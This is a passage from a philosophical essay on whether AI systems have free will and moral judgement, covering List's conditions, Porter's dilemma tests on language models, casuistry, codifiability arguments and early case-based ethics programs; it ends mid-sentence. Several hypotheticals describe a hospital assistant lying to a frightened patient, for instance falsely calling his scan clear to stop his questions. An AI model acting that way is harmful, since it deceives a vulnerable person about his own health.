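List raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes. Without that intention he would have kept his arm down, and with it he would still have raised his arm if the chair had called the vote a minute later. The exact state of his brain fails the first of these tests because, if one neuron had fired slightly later, he would have been in a different state but would still have intended to vote yes and raised his arm. The intention exists in his brain, but whether he raises his arm depends on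 the intention and not on the finer details.

Suppose someone says that the hospital's assistant offered to call the doctor because it aimed not to deceive the father. The first test requires that the assistant would have replied differently without that aim. The second requires that it would have made the same offer if the father had asked an hour later or left out a comma. If a missing comma would have led it to lie, the aim did not control the reply, even if the assistant could write well about honesty.

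### Two possible acts in a deterministic world

List reconciles real alternatives with determinism by arguing that what is possible depends on the level of description. A micro-state includes every physical detail of a system, while a macro-state leaves most of them out, so many micro-states can realise the same macro-state. Temperature is a macro-state, because different arrangements of molecules can have the same temperature. Wanting chocolate and believing there is some in the kitchen is also a macro-state.

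List illustrates the argument with a diagram of several histories over six moments, but a simpler example needs only two micro-states, *a* and *b*. Under deterministic laws of nature, *a* leads to a woman making tea, and *b* leads to her making coffee. Both realise the same macro-state, *M*, in which she wants a hot drink, likes tea and coffee, and has both in the cupboard. Let Poss(*x*) be the set of acts that can follow from state *x*.

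- Poss(*a*) = {tea}
- Poss(*b*) = {coffee}
- Poss(*M*) = {tea, coffee}

A person's macro-state can leave two actions open to her even though her micro-state, *a* or *b*, allows only one. The consequence argument starts from a complete description of the past, which settles whether she is in *a* or *b*. List thinks that questions about what people can do belong to psychology and the social sciences, which describe people by their macro-states.

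An obvious objection is that the second possibility exists only because somebody doesn't know the details. If the woman is in *a*, she will make tea, whether or not anyone knows it. List answers that indeterminism at the macro-level is a relation between macro-states, so a micro-state that settles the outcome doesn't contradict it. He and Marcus Pivato have also shown that there could coherently be an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, with no bottom level to settle the matter. But even without a bottom level, an incompatibilist can say that the woman has no control over whether she is in *a* or *b*, which alone decides what she drinks.

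### Why the weather does not choose

Tomorrow's weather is open in the same way as the woman's choice of drink. Many arrangements of air molecules fit a forecaster's readings of temperature, pressure and wind. Some lead to rain and others to sunshine, so both are possible given the readings, but nobody thinks the weather chooses between them.

List can exclude the weather because it has no goals or beliefs. He also distinguishes openness due to chance from openness due to options, which the weather lacks. When political scientists explain a vote, they assume that the voter could choose between several parties and picked one by comparing them in light of her preferences. List thinks all intentional explanations have roughly this form. A system that can be understood only through such an explanation therefore has options.

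This answer depends almost entirely on intentional agency. The model with two micro-states is the same for the sky as for the woman, so it can show that determinism leaves room for alternatives at the macro-level, but not that any of them is an option. Gideon Rosen has asked whether explaining a choice requires real options or only options that the agent imagines. List replies that economists distinguish between what a buyer could choose and the smaller set of things she considers. They do, but they can draw this distinction without deciding whether determinism leaves her able to choose anything other than what she does choose.

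The conditions are also hard to satisfy together. Causal control requires the woman to make tea in similar circumstances whenever she intends to. If *M* includes this intention, she has it in *b* too, but there she makes coffee. List's solution is to require the intention to lead to the act only in the situations closest to the actual one, while other acts remain possible in more remote ones. If *M* does not include the intention, the hidden difference between *a* and *b* decides which intention she forms, and her choice starts to look like Clara's undetermined bet. List says that the choice is still hers because she endorses the tea for her own reasons, but a compatibilist could say the same without requiring that coffee be possible.

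The exact text a language model receives is part of the micro-state. A setting called "temperature" controls how randomly the model chooses words. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, so the weights and the text determine the reply. But "a frightened patient asks for his result at night" describes thousands of possible texts, and the model may answer some truthfully and others with a lie. At that level of description, both replies are open to it. However, if only the patient's wording determines which reply he gets, the model is unreliable rather than free.

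### Martela on Voyager and Spitenik

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies the three conditions to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act. Such an agent sets itself goals, plans how to reach them and adjusts its tactics as results come in. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examines Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. Martela concludes that both seem to meet all three conditions, and that people need to assume such agents have free will to understand and predict them.

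Martela analyses these cases but runs no experiment. His conclusion about Voyager is plausible as far as intentional agency goes. If a Minecraft agent sets out to make an iron pickaxe, finds its usual cave flooded and digs elsewhere, its goal explains both why it went to the cave and why it then dug somewhere else. One could test causal control by changing only the goal in the agent's memory and seeing whether it stops looking for iron. Spitenik is a fictional drone with whatever control its author gives it, so the example can help explain what the conditions mean but cannot show whether a real drone meets them.

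Martela says these agents have "functional" free will, as opposed to "physical" free will. List rejects the distinction because he thinks it may suggest that functional free will is a lesser form. On his account, free will exists only at the level of agents, and there is no physical kind to compare it with.

Another reason to doubt that AI systems have free will is that many act only when somebody prompts them. Nyholm argues that people should see such machines as partners in a collaboration that humans start, supervise and manage. List replies that a system may have free will while it is making choices and be dormant the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. He imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. His reply applies better to such a drone than to a chatbot whose user directs every step.

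### Porter's dialogues with language models

In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) questioned two OpenAI models (ChatGPT-4 and o1-preview) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus), with the temperature set to zero. Porter described a self-driving car that must either kill two pedestrians or drive off a cliff and kill its passenger. Each model rated both outcomes on a scale from −100 to +100 and chose one. All four chose to kill the passenger. When Porter then told each model that the passenger was its mother, all four chose to kill the pedestrians.

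Next, Porter added pedestrians until each model changed its answer, and then repeated this with friends who pleaded with it and judged its decision.

| Model | Pedestrians needed to outweigh the mother | Pedestrians needed when friends pleaded |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 20 | 500 |
| o1-preview | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus | 5 | 30 |

Finally, Porter asked the models to review their decisions. All four identified inconsistencies, three disagreed with some of their earlier decisions, and two proposed adjusting their moral framework. Porter concludes that the models showed key features of compatibilist free will, such as rational deliberation and reasons-responsiveness. In a table comparing systems, Porter rates the capacity for moral agency as medium in a language model and low in a dog.

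The answers changed in a sensible direction, since every model chose to sacrifice its mother once enough other lives were at stake. But Porter's hypothesis would have failed only if the answers had stayed the same, and even a program that chose between the outcomes by counting the letters in the question would have changed its answers. A better test would also change details that should not matter, such as the colour of the pedestrians' coats, and reword each question to see whether the figure of 3 or 500 stayed the same.

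The ratings are also hard to interpret as settled values. ChatGPT-4 rated the deaths of the same two pedestrians at −90 when the passenger was a stranger and at −30 when she was its mother. Claude Sonnet 3.5's rating went from −80 to +20, which on Porter's scale makes killing them mildly desirable. Some ratings were outside the scale, including one of −175. The models may have used the numbers only to rank the two outcomes, in which case the ratings don't show how much each outcome mattered.

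A language model has no mother, so the models could answer only by playing a part. Their answers may reflect how people write about mothers. Porter also reports that the models experienced cognitive dissonance, which the paper defines as psychological discomfort at an inconsistency. The evidence is text the models wrote after Porter asked them about any dissonance they experienced. Porter acknowledges that the study used few dilemmas and few models, and considers the objection that a model's moral reasoning only imitates human values. Porter replies, following Dennett, that an agent's values can be its own wherever they came from, provided it can reason about them and act on them. That may be right, but the models in these dialogues did not have to act on their values.

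### Evidence of stable beliefs and goals

A model may have no view on lying to patients if it tells one user that it is always wrong and another that it is often kind. List takes this objection seriously. He cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that a model might well form beliefs because an accurate picture of the world helps it to predict text, and that whether it does is largely an empirical matter. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found in 2023 that language models' internal representations of places and dates remained stable when the prompt was reworded. This is some evidence of stable beliefs, but such beliefs do not give a model goals.

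Philosophers also disagree about what such evidence could prove. Jerry Fodor held that to believe something is to have a sentence in an inner language of thought that plays the right part in causing behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that it is hard to deny that language agents have beliefs and desires in this sense, because their language of thought is English. It adds that psychofunctionalists, who define belief by its role in an empirical theory of human cognition, may disagree because these agents' internal workings are so different from those of humans. *Against Coercion* (2026) holds that any system with the right functional states has beliefs and desires, whatever it is made of, but says that whether current models have aims is a more complex question.

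*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) sets a higher standard. A belief must mean something to whoever holds it, not only to people interpreting the system from outside. Moral responsibility also requires reasons, commitments and the ability to attribute one's acts to oneself. No behavioural test could show that a state means something to the model. But a commitment should affect what a system does, so experiments could at least show that a model lacks one.

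The most useful evidence of intentional agency would be the same belief guiding different tasks. If the hospital's assistant told the father that his result had not arrived, and then booked him an appointment with a cancer specialist, this would suggest that it represented the diagnosis and was hiding it. If its statements and bookings were unrelated, there would be little reason to credit it with a belief. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found that some models' justifications did not match their choices, which counts against crediting those models with the values they state. It does not show that they have no values, since people's behaviour often departs from their principles too.

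One way to test whether a system has a goal is to block its usual route to that goal. If it has the goal, it should look for another route, and should stop when the goal is no longer worth the effort. The test also bears on alternative possibilities, because it helps to show whether treating the system as choosing among options predicts its behaviour better than a list of its habits does.

To test for causal control, researchers have to change a network's representation of a goal, keep the input the same and see whether the behaviour changes. Some have done this with representations of emotion. Finding the representation is not enough, because the network may not use it. If an agent keeps its plans as text, researchers can edit the text instead.

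Anyone applying such a test also has to specify which system is being tested. The same weights can produce a truthful nurse character in one conversation and a swindler in another, depending on the instructions. List attributes free will to the whole system that makes the choices, not to the computer running it. On this view, the assistant the hospital has set up could have stable goals even if the underlying model had none. The hospital could then replace one agent with another by rewriting a page of instructions.

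### Can the system revise its ultimate goals?

Even an AI system with stable goals might not have free will. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, argues that List's conditions are necessary for free will but not sufficient, and distinguishes three levels.

1. Functional autonomy is the ability to pursue fixed ends flexibly without a person intervening at the time. Self-driving cars have it, and so do language models in routine tasks.
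2. Strong free will adds the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of one's values. The paper holds that this requires phenomenal consciousness and emotions such as guilt, pride and regret.
3. Moral responsibility adds sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on one's reasons.

The paper places all current AI systems at the level of functional autonomy. Following Robert Kane, it argues that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends, and that a goal supplied by a developer does not become the machine's own, however cleverly the machine pursues it. The paper also warns, much as Véliz does, that developers will escape blame if people call such systems free.

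*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* wrongly says that List rejects emergence, the idea that higher-level features arise from lower-level processes without reducing to them. He describes free will as an emergent phenomenon and argues that intentions cause actions. The paper makes a stronger point when it cites studies in which people attributed free will to robots only if they took the robots to be conscious. These studies show how people use the term rather than what free will is, but List can't simply ignore them, because he defends his own requirement of alternative possibilities partly by appeal to common sense.

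The ability to revise goals seems to matter. Suppose the hospital instructs its assistant to keep patients calm, and the assistant concludes that the father's calm is not worth a lie. It has limited one aim for the sake of another, but the hospital or the developers supplied both. A nurse who reached the same conclusion would also rely on values she learned from other people. If freedom requires that none of a person's values came from outside, nobody is free. But if it is enough to be able to criticise each aim in the light of the others, a machine might meet that condition, and researchers could test whether it does.

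According to the paper, a machine would also have to be conscious, because caring about values requires felt experience. Véliz and Semler disagree on this point, and calling goals "ultimate" does not help settle it. List treats free will as only one condition for responsibility, so developers could not use his account alone to shift blame to their machines.

### Free will without moral agency

List thinks animals may have free will in his sense, although they arguably lack the capacity for moral cognition that responsibility requires. A fox outside a henhouse may have a goal, several ways in and control over which one it takes, but a farmer does not think it does wrong by killing the hens. Martela also says free will is not enough for moral responsibility. He says AI has no moral compass unless somebody programs one into it, and that it needs one more as developers give it more freedom.

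The hospital's assistant could meet all three of List's conditions even if its only goal were to end each conversation as quickly as possible. If it falsely told the father that his scan was clear, to stop his questions, it would have acted on its own goal, it could have replied differently, and its goal would have controlled what it said. To be a moral agent, it would also have to recognise that the lie wronged him and be able to tell the truth for that reason.

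## How moral reasoning from cases works, and whether it can be written as rules

A nurse has to connect her general beliefs about honesty with the father's particular situation to see that a lie would wrong him. Casuistry is a way of making that connection by comparing his case with others on which people already agree. Lawyers and hospital ethics committees often reason this way, but in ordinary use "casuistry" is an insult for making clever excuses.

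### From the confessional to the ethics committee

Casuistry goes back to Aristotle, but it flourished from about 1550 to 1650, when Catholic priests, especially Jesuits, used it to hear confessions. A priest had to judge how serious each sin was and what penance to give. He could not judge a starving man who had taken a loaf by the commandment against stealing alone. Casuists wrote books of cases to help priests, often starting with a plain theft and then changing the circumstances one at a time.

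The method was open to abuse. Under a doctrine called probabilism, a penitent could follow an opinion that a theologian had defended even if the opposite opinion was more probable. There were enough theologians to excuse almost any act. In the *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), the French mathematician Blaise Pascal accused casuists of making confession painless for the rich. He attacked Thomas Sanchez, who allowed a man to swear falsely that he had not done something if he silently added a qualification such as "on a certain day". A nurse who reasoned like this could tell the father that no result had arrived and silently add "in the last five minutes". Pope Innocent XI condemned 65 lax propositions in 1679, and the word "casuistry" has had a bad name ever since.

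Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended casuistry in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), arguing that Pascal had exposed the misuse of a sound method. Both had worked in the 1970s for a US national commission on research with human subjects. Its members held different religious and philosophical views, yet they often agreed on whether a particular kind of experiment was acceptable, and disagreed mainly when they explained why. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people can be surer of their verdict on a case than of any principle that would justify it.

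### The method applied to the father's question

The method has roughly five steps.

1. Describe the circumstances.
2. Find the paradigm cases, on which people agree.
3. Order other cases by their distance from the paradigms, and place the new case among them.
4. Weigh the differences.
5. Reach a presumptive verdict, which stands unless a new circumstance upsets it.

The father in the hospital is an adult with a clear mind who has asked for his own result. It is night, he is alone, and he has nothing to decide before morning. A doctor could be at his bedside in twenty minutes. He let his daughter see his record but never agreed that she could keep it from him.

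Three paradigm cases seem relevant. In the first, a patient asks his doctor what a scan showed because he has to choose a treatment, and nearly everyone agrees that the doctor should tell him. In the second, a patient has said before the scan that he does not want to hear bad news, and the staff should respect this. In the third, a doctor wrongs a dying woman by telling her, at her husband's request, that she is cured.

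A patient who asks at an appointment but has nothing to decide yet is very close to the first paradigm. The father, alone at night, is a little further from it. A man who says "I suppose you'd tell me if it was serious", which may not be a question, is further still.

The father is much closer to the patient at the appointment than to the patient who did not want to know, because he asked. The main difference is that the patient at the appointment has a doctor with him who can answer his next question. That is a reason to fetch a doctor for the father, but not to lie to him. The daughter's wish is a reason to telephone her, but it does not mean that her father would rather not know.

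So by default, the assistant should say that a result has come in and offer to call the doctor. That verdict might change if no doctor could come until Monday, or if the father said he had guessed weeks ago and would rather not have a stranger in the room. Either fact would make his case more like that of the patient at the appointment.

### Deduction, balancing and particularism

A philosopher who reasons by deduction starts with a principle. If lying is always wrong, and telling the father that his scan was clear would be a lie, then telling him so would be wrong. The conclusion is as certain as the premises, but few people accept "always" once they imagine a murderer asking where his victim is hiding. Casuists point out that people reject such principles because of cases like this one, which suggests that they trust their judgments about cases more than the principles.

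Much of medical ethics relies on several principles, such as the four in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: respecting patients' autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. None automatically outranks the others, so a doctor has to weigh them in each case. Respecting autonomy is a reason to tell the father at once, while avoiding harm is a reason to wait for someone who can support him. The four principles make it harder to overlook a consideration, but the doctor still has to judge how much a twenty-minute delay matters. A casuist would compare it with another case, such as a nurse asking a patient to wait while she finds the doctor, which nobody thinks violates the patient's autonomy.

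Particularism is more sceptical of principles than casuistry is. Jonathan Dancy, its best-known defender, holds that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, so moral judgement needs no general principles. In one of his examples, borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but not if he stole it from a library. Likewise, the daughter's wish to be in the room is a reason to wait if her father would want her there, but a reason not to wait if he hopes to take in the news before he has to comfort her.

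A casuist can accept all this but still gives settled cases more authority than a thorough particularist can. For the particularist, any feature might count the opposite way in a new case, so the verdict on the patient at the appointment is only a hint about what to do for the father. The casuist applies that verdict to the father unless somebody can point to a relevant difference.

### Arras's criticisms

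The philosopher John Arras was sympathetic to the revival of casuistry but raised several problems with it in *Getting Down to Cases* (1991). One is that a case must be described before it can be compared with others, and the description may decide the comparison. In 1988 an American medical journal published an anonymous doctor's account of being called at night to a woman of twenty who was dying of ovarian cancer and struggling to breathe. She said, "Let's get this over with," and the doctor gave her a morphine injection that killed her. Jonsen used this case to demonstrate casuistry. The case is close to murder if described as a doctor killing a patient after meeting her minutes earlier, but close to good care if described as a doctor relieving a dying woman's distress. Both descriptions are accurate, and comparing cases does not show which to use.

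Similarities between cases raise the same difficulty. The father resembles the patient at the appointment because both asked, but he may also resemble the patient who did not want to know, because both are afraid. A casuist needs some prior idea of which similarity matters, and critics suspect that this idea is an unstated moral theory.

The choice of paradigms also depends on who is choosing. In 1961 Donald Oken reported that about 90 per cent of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When other researchers used the same questionnaire at another hospital in the late 1970s, 97 per cent of the doctors preferred to tell them. A casuist among Oken's doctors might have started from a paradigm in which a kind doctor spares his patient the truth, followed every step of the method, and concluded that the father should hear nothing. Arras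 worried that casuistry was too conventional for this reason, since it works out the consequences of what people already agree on and so may not help when a whole profession is mistaken.

### Casuistry as common law

Arras also described casuistry as a common-law morality, after the English and American tradition in which judges make law by deciding cases. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, uses this comparison to answer some of the criticisms. In a common-law decision, the judge describes the facts, poses a legal question, reasons about it, states a ruling in general terms and applies it to the parties. Later courts follow the ruling. Paulo thinks a moral paradigm similarly gives people a tentative rule, and that they should keep the original circumstances in mind when unsure whether the rule fits a new case.

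A court can sometimes overrule a precedent. It can also distinguish the new case, which means narrowing the old rule so that it doesn't cover that case. According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, the narrowed rule must be the old one with a further condition added, and it must still justify the decision in the original case.

Suppose the case of the patient at the appointment established the rule "if a patient asks for his result, tell him". The hospital could narrow this to "if a patient asks for his result and someone who can explain it is present, tell him". The doctor was present at the appointment, so the narrower rule still requires telling that patient his result. It does not require the assistant to tell the father his diagnosis while he is alone.

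This makes casuistry less rigid, but Raz's conditions are easy to satisfy. If no family objected in the original case, the rule "If a patient asks for his result and his family does not object, tell him" also meets both conditions, and it would let the daughter stop the staff from telling the patient. Paulo acknowledges that the conditions only limit the possible rules. People still need a way to distinguish good reasons for narrowing a rule from bad ones.

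### Consistency Reasoning Casuistry

Paulo finds part of the answer in a theory by Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar. One of their examples is Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter who collapsed at a family's door while the Nazis were hunting him. The mother feared that the Nazis would murder her family if they found him, and reluctantly concluded that they should hand him over. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. The idea of anyone surrendering Marius repelled her. She could see no relevant difference between him and Jan, and changed her mind.

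Campbell and Kumar think people feel this kind of inconsistency as discomfort, and respond by revising one of the verdicts or looking for a difference between the cases. They can then test the proposed difference with another case. For example, Peter Singer argued that anyone who would ruin a suit to save a child drowning in a pond should also give up luxuries to feed a starving child abroad. Someone might object that many other people could feed the starving child. Singer replied by imagining other people standing round the pond doing nothing. Their inaction does not seem to excuse leaving the child to drown.

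A nurse could test the rule about family objections by imagining that she was the patient and that her brother had told the staff to keep her result from her. If this would outrage her, she has to give up the rule or explain how the father differs from her.

Paulo combines this test with common-law rules and calls the result Consistency Reasoning Casuistry. He thinks the test is not enough by itself because most moral problems do not involve pairs of similar cases with conflicting verdicts. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, for example, had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French forces. He needed a more specific version of his duty to his family or his country, because comparing the two responses would not have shown either to be a mistake. Rules also make people more predictable. As a community settles more cases, its members can apply more rules directly and need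 fewer comparisons.

This theory deals fairly well with the problem of likenesses, because people can test a proposed likeness instead of just asserting it. It deals less well with shared error. If one of Oken's doctors would have wanted to know his own diagnosis, he could have discovered that he wasn't treating his patients as he would want to be treated. But a doctor who would have preferred not to know would have been consistent, even though most doctors today would say he was wrong to deceive patients who asked.

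Paulo sees a similar limit in Jan's case, because Marius's question might not have worked if his mother had regarded Jan as an outsider. He replies that one could then ask whether it was right to treat Jan as an outsider. But she might have a consistent answer to that too.

### The argument from codifiability

Consistency Reasoning Casuistry produces rules, but it does not make moral judgement codifiable. To be codifiable, moral judgement would have to be captured in a finite set of rules that people could apply without further judgement. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a definition on which even a "morally uneducated person" could apply such rules competently in any situation. Paulo's rules remain open to change, and when an unexpected case arises, somebody has to judge whether it calls for one.

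In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser base an argument against autonomous weapons on the claim that morality cannot be written as rules.

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

They support the second premise with John McDowell's claim, which he traces to Aristotle, that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. They add that many philosophers who believe in principles also think people need judgement to apply them. John Stuart Mill, for example, thought human affairs were too complicated for rules of conduct without exceptions.

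Written law can also leave its standards open. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, examines what a weapon would have to do to follow the laws of war. One of these laws requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths in operations at sea or in the air. The text doesn't define "reasonable", so the law could be very demanding or hardly restrict anyone. People also make unwritten exceptions to rules. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) notes that rules partly drive human moral judgement, but that people sometimes agree it is right to break them. For example, most people in a queue would let a man go first if his child was about to be sick.

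Purves, Jenkins and Strawser spend much less time on the first premise. They cite Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued that explicit computer instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge people use to make decisions. They admit they could be mistaken, but say that if they are right, the conclusion holds for all future machines as well as present ones.

### Rules that state morality and rules that run a machine

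In this argument, "rule" can mean a statement of part of morality, such as "Do not lie to patients", or a command that makes a machine run, such as Schieman's example, "If the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right". Computer commands leave nothing to interpret, and an operating system may need 100 million lines of them, whereas a single moral rule against harming people can apply to wars, sport and quarrels between small children.

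The argument works well against a program that engineers write to apply a moral code, because its instructions have to spell out the code. A language model is different. Its instructions are for multiplying and adding numbers and contain nothing about patients or lies. It may have learned something about honesty from its training examples without anyone stating what honesty requires. So if the first premise means that somebody must first write morality down as rules, it is false of learning systems. Human neurons also obey laws of physics and chemistry, but a complete list of those laws would not be a moral code.

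Someone could revive the argument by pointing out that a trained network consists of a finite list of numbers and a procedure for using them. If the network always judged correctly, a clerk with no moral education could in principle reach the right verdict in every case by doing the calculations by hand. The numbers and procedure would then be a code of a sort, so anyone who thinks that no such code exists must deny that a network could always judge correctly.

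But people do not always judge correctly either, and a moral agent needs only to be competent. To exclude machines, one would have to claim that no finite procedure could judge even as well as a good nurse. That claim would be false if a computer could simulate her brain, because the simulation would be such a procedure. McDowell's remarks don't support the claim, since he was discussing generalisations that a person could state and follow. The clerk could do all his sums without learning why it was wrong to lie to the father. If "codifiable" means that moral judgement can be stated as principles, the second premise is plausible, but the first is false of learning systems. If it covers any finite procedure, the first premise may be true, but the second needs a much stronger defence.

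Groff and Symons (2023) argue in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* that practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, depends neither on rules nor on generalisation. If so, a network that generalises from examples lacks it, just as a rulebook does. However, their standard is Aristotle's person of practical wisdom, which most people who make moral decisions don't meet. It is also hard to see how a young nurse could become wise without generalising to some extent from the patients she has known.

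Another worry is that nobody can be sure what a machine has learned from its rules or examples. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021), which draws on Wittgenstein, argues that there may be no final rule that guarantees the right interpretation of all the others. The paper does not rule out machine judgment, but it suggests that a machine able to interpret moral rules would express its character in doing so, and that nobody could guarantee in advance that people would approve of its values.

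Learning from examples has a similar weakness. If every patient in the training examples who was told bad news immediately was under sixty, a system might learn to decide by age. Casuists face the same problem when they judge which likenesses between cases matter, and only experiments can show how well a particular system handles it.

Queloz (2025) gives a reason to expect moral questions to be especially difficult for language models. When truths form a system, a model can use some of them to check or infer others. But values often conflict, so knowing what is right in one case may be a poor guide to the next. Queloz concludes that people can rely less on models to deliberate about what to do, and that human agency has to play a larger part. This argument is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that a machine cannot judge a case, since people also have to decide between conflicting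 values.

A machine might also be able to do what morality requires without exercising judgement. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, accepts that AI systems lack practical judgement but argues that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have a functional equivalent. On this view, they can form maxims, or general policies of action, that take account of the morally important facts.

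Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede that an autonomous weapon might make fewer mistakes than a soldier, but they also object that it would not act for the right reasons. This second objection does not depend on whether moral reasoning can be written as rules. It raises the question on which Véliz and Semler disagree, whether an unfeeling machine can respond to reasons.

### The argument from the halting problem

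Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, bases an argument on the rules that run a machine, so it does not confuse them with moral rules. The argument relies on Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem. Some programs finish, while others run for ever, for instance because they keep repeating the same step. The halting problem is to write one program that can examine any program and its input and correctly determine whether that program will finish.

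No such program can exist. Suppose somebody had written one, called *H*. Another program, *D*, could then run *H* to check whether *D* itself will finish, and do the opposite of what *H* predicts. *D* runs for ever if *H* outputs yes and stops if *H* outputs no, so *H* is wrong about *D* in either case.

Passamonti imagines a military drone that has learned three commitments from data: to destroy military targets (especially aircraft), to minimise harm to civilians, and to respect international law. The drone is about to strike an airbase when civilians gather beside the target. It must decide whether to abort, and it continues towards the target while it decides.

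He then imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" meant to predict whether the drone will reach a decision. He argues that the halting problem makes a certain prediction impossible, so the drone might strike only because its calculation never ended. He thinks a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances and in time, and concludes that no machine that learned its principles from data can be a moral agent.

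Turing's result does not support this conclusion. It rules out a checker that works for every program, but showing that a particular program will finish is often easy. A language model normally performs a limited number of operations for each token, and its developers can limit the number of tokens. The drone's designers could add a timer that aborts the strike if the calculation takes longer than two seconds. Even if nobody could predict whether a machine would reach a decision, it might still reach one every time.

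Passamonti might answer that when the timer runs out, the drone carries out its designers' earlier decision rather than making its own. This seems right about a simple timer. But an officer with standing orders to hold fire when in doubt also relies on an earlier decision, and we don't conclude that he is incapable of moral judgement.

Turing's result holds however a machine acquired its principles. Passamonti leaves open how far his argument applies to machines whose moral rules engineers wrote by hand. A program with hand-written rules could also run for ever, for instance if it kept searching for an action that satisfied every rule when none existed.

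His standard would also exclude people. He says a human operator would always make a new decision, even if only to carry on. But people sometimes freeze, and nobody can guarantee that a particular operator will decide before the missile hits. If a computer could simulate the operator's brain, the halting problem would apply to her as much as to the drone. If no computer could, that would be an important difference between people and machines, but Passamonti would have to argue for it separately.

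Lack of time is a more realistic problem than a calculation that never ends. Passamonti cites an argument by Stenseke that moral problems are mathematically intractable because they involve so many combinations of choices. A machine that tried to trace every consequence of every possible reply would not finish before the father fell asleep. A nurse could not trace them all either, but she might remember another patient who asked the same question at night and start from what was right for him.

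## What computers have done with moral cases

Since the 1990s, programmers have tried to make computers use earlier cases as this nurse does. The first programs compared cases in steps that anyone could read. Later systems learned from large numbers of human judgements, or from text in general, so researchers have to test them to find out how they judge. A good result from either kind means less if a person has already picked out the facts that matter, because picking them out is a large part of making a moral judgement. In the nurse's case, that person might type in that the father is alone, has asked for his own result and never agreed to let his daughter hide it.

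### Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

*Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes a program that compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. McLaren and Ashley drew on the revival of casuistry, especially a five-step method by the medical ethicist Carson Strong. Strong's last step is to decide which paradigm case the new case most resembles. Truth-Teller does not make that decision, but it produces the kind of comparison a person would need to make it.

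The program works from a ready-made description of each case because it cannot read a story. The description lists the people involved, how they are related, what the person with the secret could do, and the reasons for each option. The relationships come from a list of about 80. Every reason falls under one of four headings: fairness, truthfulness, producing benefit and avoiding harm.

In one example, Victor is a young lawyer who must decide whether to admit that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction his client needs. Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers halfway through the season that the star player is three months too old. The program compares the two cases in four phases.

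1. **Alignment.** It matches similar reasons. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the other teams have a right to a game played by the rules, so both reasons count as fairness. Terry also has a reason to set the children an example of honesty, which matches nothing in Victor's case.
2. **Qualification.** It marks reasons as stronger or weaker. Fairness counts for more in Victor's case because clients place great trust in their lawyers. Victor might also tell the truth to win goodwill, which the program marks as selfish and unprincipled.
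3. **Marshalling.** It selects the likenesses and differences that would make the best argument.
4. **Interpretation.** It turns the selection into English.

The resulting text contains one argument that Victor has the stronger reason to be honest, because his client trusts him, and another that Terry does, because children will learn from him and his motives are all principled. The program draws no conclusion about what either man should do. It also identifies some pairs of cases as poor comparisons. When the second case was about a murderer who asks Josh for the address of his last surviving ex-wife, the output included the explanation that a life was at stake only in Josh's case.

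Five ethicists, including Strong, graded 20 of the program's comparisons on a scale of 1 to 10, as if undergraduates had written them. McLaren and Ashley mixed in two comparisons written by people, without revealing which they were. The program's comparisons averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context, while the human ones averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8. Two human texts are too few for a firm comparison, and they dealt with different pairs of cases, as McLaren and Ashley acknowledge. Several graders complained that the program's comparisons never covered what would follow if the facts were different. This is a serious gap because casuists test whether cases are alike by changing the circumstances.

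McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, dealt with engineering ethics. Given a new dilemma, it retrieved past cases and professional principles that seemed to apply, and left the verdict to the user. An engineer may agree that public safety comes first and still not know whether it requires her to report a client. Past decisions help by showing how experienced people have applied the principle. But somebody had to rewrite each case in a restricted language that the program could process, and decide which events to include.

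### MoralDM

MoralDM does reach verdicts, and Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, designed it to match people's, even where a utilitarian would disagree. In their main example, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Most participants in a psychological study chose not to divert it. Some psychologists explain such answers by sacred values, which people refuse to trade against anything else and which make them less sensitive to the numbers involved.

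A person first rewrites the story in simplified English and states what each option would cause. Software then translates this version into logic, with some human help and a database of 1.2 million facts about everyday life. The program scores each option by adding up its consequences. Diverting the convoy saves 1,000 lives and loses 100, so it scores 900, while doing nothing scores −900.

The program then checks whether the two scores, *A* and *B*, are close enough to ignore the difference. They are close if

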